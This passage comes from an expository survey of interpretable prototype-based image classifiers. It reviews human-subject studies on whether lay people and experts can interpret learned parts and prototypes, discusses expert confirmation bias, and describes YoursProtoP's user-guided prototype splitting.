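More recent designs give people somewhat clearer pictures. DisParQ learns parts without class labels and divides each image among at most 16 of them, assigning every location to exactly one part. *DisParQ* (2026) reports a study in which 120 native English speakers compared its parts with those of PIP-Net and of CFM, another method that learns visual concepts and marks where they occur.

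Each participant answered 42 questions, which took about nine minutes. In half of them, participants saw the patches that activated a prototype most and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly they all showed the same visual feature. In the other half, they also saw a new photograph with four marked regions and had to say which one the prototype corresponded to. They could answer "none of the above", so guessing would succeed at most 25% of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers, where PartImageNet is a set of varied photographs with outlined object parts:

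| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

Lay people did far better than chance with all three methods, so they can learn something from a few patches and apply it to a new photograph. Even with the best method, they chose the wrong region or none in three cases out of ten.

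The survey showed that people's sense that a set of patches belongs together is a poor guide to whether they can find the next one. On birds, participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but located both about equally well. On PartImageNet, they rated all three methods similarly low for consistency but located DisParQ's parts 16 points more often than PIP-Net's.

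The comparison between the methods is less certain than one might expect from the number of participants, because every method's score depends on only 21 prototypes. The survey had three versions, each with seven prototypes per method for each kind of question. The statistical tests compare participants, so they are evidence that other people would probably get similar results with the same prototypes, but other prototypes might give different results.

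People who can locate a part may still not know what the network records about it. For each part, DisParQ also stores an "attribute", which encodes how the part looks in a given image, such as what type of wheel a car has. Removing the attributes lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on DisParQ's output by 12.2 points. An attribute is a list of 16 code numbers, each between 1 and 64, and like a prototype, it has no name. The survey tested whether people could find the wheel, but not whether they could tell which property of the wheel the code had recorded.

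### Foreseeing mistakes

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from a simulated racing car. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) explains a trained driving program with one prototype for each action: accelerate, brake, steer left and steer right. Each prototype is a whole scene from earlier drives. The system compares the current scene with all four prototypes using ProtoPNet's similarity formula, and the similarities determine what the car does. The car drove as well as it did under the original program.

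Two groups of 25 people looked at 20 scenes and rated from 1 to 5 whether the car would drive safely. One group saw the prototypes, and the other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. In ten scenes from the normal track, where the car drove safely, both groups gave similar ratings. The other ten came from an altered track with new road types and red obstacles, where the car failed. In these scenes, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes gave ratings closer to what happened.

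Predicting a failure is harder and more useful than adding up scores, so this result deserves some weight. But the pictures may have helped without explaining anything. They showed participants the car's usual surroundings, and every unusual scene in this study ended in failure, so a person could have done well by distrusting any scene unlike the pictures. To test for this, the researchers could have shown another group random scenes from the normal track, or included altered scenes that the car handled safely.

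*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) suggests that the choice of examples matters too. In the study, 98 native English speakers saw handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Each digit came with an ordinary neural network's answer and three training examples of the digit the network had chosen. Participants judged whether each of the 36 answers was correct, and half were wrong.

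One group saw the examples whose features were closest to the digit in question. The other saw typical examples. Ford and Keane chose these by comparing training images with the median image of the class in the regions that mattered most for recognising that class. On average, the typical examples were further from the digit in question (6.9 against 4.9) but closer to the median image (4.1 against 5.6).

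Participants rated how correct the network's answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who saw typical examples gave wrong answers an average of 2.49, compared with 2.83 among those who saw the closest examples. The two groups rated correct answers nearly the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. Typical examples therefore made errors easier to notice without making people doubt correct answers, and they also led to faster decisions.

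This probably happens because a misread digit resembles some untypical examples of the wrong class, and a method that looks for the closest examples will find them. Ford and Keane tested explanations added to a finished network, so the result may not carry over to networks that decide by comparing the input with prototypes. But ProtoPNet and its successors also show their strongest matches, and if the same thing happens there, the most convincing pair of pictures could make a mistake harder to notice.

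In these studies, better judgement did not necessarily lead to more trust. Vamshi and Yang note that prototypes helped people anticipate failures even if they did not increase overall confidence. Ford and Keane describe a gap between the quality of an explanation and how much people trust the system, and leave closing it to future work.

### Why components need an expert

Lay people could do all of these tests with everyday knowledge or what they learned from the pictures. Most people know what a wheel is and can see that a red obstacle doesn't belong on a racing track. But telling a fish crow from a common raven requires knowledge that the pictures don't provide.

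In classification by components, the reader sees the ten training patches that activated a component most, without captions. The reader has to notice what the patches have in common, then decide which of those properties could distinguish one species from another. Suppose all ten show the black beak of a bird against the sky. They share a colour, a body part, a background and perhaps a viewing angle. An ornithologist will notice that the beaks are hooked like a raven's, but someone who doesn't know that beak shape matters has no reason to choose it over colour.

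Saralajew and colleagues write that interpreting their components is complex and requires expert knowledge. For example, they labeled one component that separated the crow from the raven "smooth throat feathers". This label makes sense to a person who knows that ravens have larger throat feathers, but anyone else might just see something dark in the patches.

The choice of backbone affects how much knowledge a reader needs. With ResNet-50, the network tended to learn areas of similar colour, as PIP-Net does. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it learned more features such as a pointed beak, regardless of the bird's species or colour. A lay person can name a red patch immediately, but the researchers consider such colour components less reliable for prediction, so the easiest components to name may not be the most useful to the network.

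Absent features are harder to read because the photograph contains nothing to point at. When the network used the absence of water as evidence for a cardinal, the reader had to infer what was missing from patches of other photographs. Saralajew and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network learned that cardinals live away from the coast, in places such as forests. An ornithologist might accept this evidence, since birdwatchers also consider habitat, but a developer might reject it as a background shortcut that would fail for a cardinal beside a pond. Both judgements rely on the label "water", although the patches could also share a blue colour or a smooth texture.

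Knowledge of birds is not always enough to interpret a component, even for a team that has studied its own network closely. For the fish crow, Saralajew and colleagues also examined the evidence for the wrong answer, "common raven". They could not interpret the component that contributed most to the raven's score, and it contributed more than any other component they examined for either species. They argue that the network relies on many components, so the others can outweigh a meaningless one, and the fish crow did score higher here. This is a good argument for the network's accuracy, but an explanation of the raven's score in terms of beaks and feathers still omits the largest contribution.

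Expertise doesn't explain the weights of the components either. An expert may know that beaks distinguish ravens from crows better than throats do, but the network's weights may have other causes.

Ford and Keane cite cognitive science research that helps explain the limits of expertise. Experts become better at perceiving the material they work with, but they lose this advantage in unfamiliar domains. Ornithologists have practice looking at birds, but nobody has comparable practice with the features of a particular backbone, which may group patches in ways that field guides don't describe.

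### Expectations

Experts also bring expectations that can affect how they read prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues warn that a user's mental model, meaning what they already believe about how the task works, could largely shape how they interpret components, especially in deep networks. A reader who knows that the network answered "raven" will look for signs of a raven in the patches, and will easily find them in ten patches of a raven's head. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

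Readers have trouble noticing this bias in themselves because their descriptions are usually true of the pictures. The beaks really are hooked, but the reader can't see whether the component would have responded just as strongly to straight ones. Experts may be more prone to this error than lay people in one respect. They can think of many differences between two birds, so they will probably find one that fits a patch, where someone who can think of only one may admit to being puzzled.

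Agreement among experts is weaker evidence of what a component represents than it may seem. Two ornithologists who learned from the same field guides may both say "hooked beak" because both know that people identify ravens this way. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had described the component before learning which species it counted towards.

All the participants described so far were lay people, so the results don't show how doctors would use a prototype network. A doctor who sees the prediction "malignant" beside similar images from earlier patients may make a better decision because the prediction is good, even without looking at the images. To measure what the prototypes add, a study has to compare doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who also see the prototypes. It also has to report individual results. If the prototypes help half of the doctors correct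 their mistakes, but the other half accept wrong predictions because the matches look plausible, the average may not change.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude from their warning that the field needs, and still lacks, quantitative ways to assess interpretations. In one measurement that doesn't depend on the viewer's judgement, they compared how the weights for different species are distributed over the components, using a measure that is larger the more two distributions differ. The black-footed albatross differed by 1.1 from the closely related Laysan albatross, but by 4.4 from the least auklet and 5.1 from the crested auklet, which are much more distantly related. The network therefore seems to use similar components for similar birds. This supports the claim that the components are organised sensibly, but it doesn't show what any of them stands for.

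### Labels from experts

Experts can help shape prototypes during training instead of interpreting them afterwards. *Personalized Interpretability* gives the example of a network by Barnett and colleagues for breast lesions on mammograms. Its training uses pixel-level labels and penalises prototypes that respond to irrelevant areas of the image, such as the edge of the scan.

Such labels take a lot of work. Asking experts to judge whole prototypes from a few images takes less effort, and one judgement can apply to many images, but this works only if the expert notices the fault in the pictures.

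Such labels also specify which region the network should use, but not which feature of that region it should respond to. A radiologist may outline a lesion because its border is irregular, but a prototype confined to that border could still respond to its brightness. The radiologist would then see the prototype in the right place and have even less reason to suspect that it responds to something other than irregularity.

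The labels also depend on how much detail the annotators chose. When a photograph shows an animal's head close up, DisParQ may divide it into snout, eyes, ears and fur, while PartImageNet's annotators marked the whole head as one part. This lowers DisParQ's score, which its developers attribute to the labels. A veterinarian might prefer the finer division, but "head" would probably be enough for most other people.

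### Splitting a prototype in two

*Personalized Interpretability* proposes a different remedy, YoursProtoP, which lets each user decide what a prototype should mean. Some prototypes in PIP-Net mix several features, such as one that matched the heads of some birds and the wings of others. YoursProtoP splits such a prototype in two.

The software first duplicates the prototype, so that there are two copies. The user then sorts the prototype's patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "something else". Training adjusts only the two copies. For each patch in group A, the error is −log(p), where p is the activation of the first copy. Group B uses the same formula with the second copy. If a patch from group A activates the first copy at 0.5, the error is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The copies share a softmax, so raising one activation tends to lower the other. A further term penalises either copy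 if its activation on patches that belong to other prototypes exceeds about 0.095. Afterwards, the software fits new weights between the two prototypes and the classes.

The software picks out the most suspicious prototypes so that users don't have to search through hundreds of them. It links patches with similar latent vectors and looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype is a good candidate for splitting if it has two such groups that are far apart.

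The researchers tested the method with 54 lay people, 18 for each of three datasets. Each participant saw the ten prototypes that the software considered most inconsistent. These are the results in percent:

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent | Judged better after the split | Agreement between users | Agreement with the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 | 92 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 | 78 |
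| Cats and dogs | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 | 54 |

Users took six to ten minutes on average to make roughly 95 to 120 decisions, far less than labelling pixels would take. The researchers also let the software split ten bird prototypes without a user. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%, and purity, the share of patches that contain the same body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90. The method may not work as well for many prototypes at once, because on a synthetic set of bird pictures accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

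Participants saw only the worst candidates, so the high rates of inconsistency don't describe PIP-Net as a whole. Users' satisfaction with the results is also hard to interpret. For cats and dogs, users agreed only half the time on how to sort the patches, yet they rated 80% of the splits based on their own labels as improvements. The researchers suspect that these prototypes contained more than two features, so any division into two was partly arbitrary. If users can divide the same prototype in different ways and all be pleased, their approval shows that the network now suits them, but not that they found the features the prototype originally combined.

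Some prototypes may also look inconsistent because users overlook a feature that the matching patches share. If a prototype matches heads and wings with the same unusual texture, a person looking for body parts will call it a mixture and split it. The new prototypes will be easier to name, but the split will hide why the network grouped the patches.

### Whether an expert finds the network's reason

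The agreement between users and the software is nonetheless some of the better evidence that people can recognise distinctions inside a network. The software grouped the patches using only their latent vectors, and people sorted the bird patches the same way 92% of the time. The evidence is limited because the software had chosen prototypes with two clearly separate groups, and agreement was much lower on cats and dogs. People and the software may also have formed the same groups for different reasons.

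After a user splits a prototype and the network trains on the user's groups, the description "this one responds to heads" fits the network better because training has made it fit. The user has partly replaced the network's earlier reason rather than discovered it. This may be enough for someone who wants a usable tool, but it is of little help in explaining a decision the network made before the edit.

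An expert's interpretation of an unedited network is best treated as a hypothesis. If an ornithologist looks at ten patches and concludes that a component detects hooked beaks, others can test that claim, though without the ornithologist's knowledge of birds they might not have thought of it. One test is to straighten the beak in a photograph and change nothing else. If the activation stays high, "hooked beak" does not describe what the component detects, even though it describes ravens accurately.
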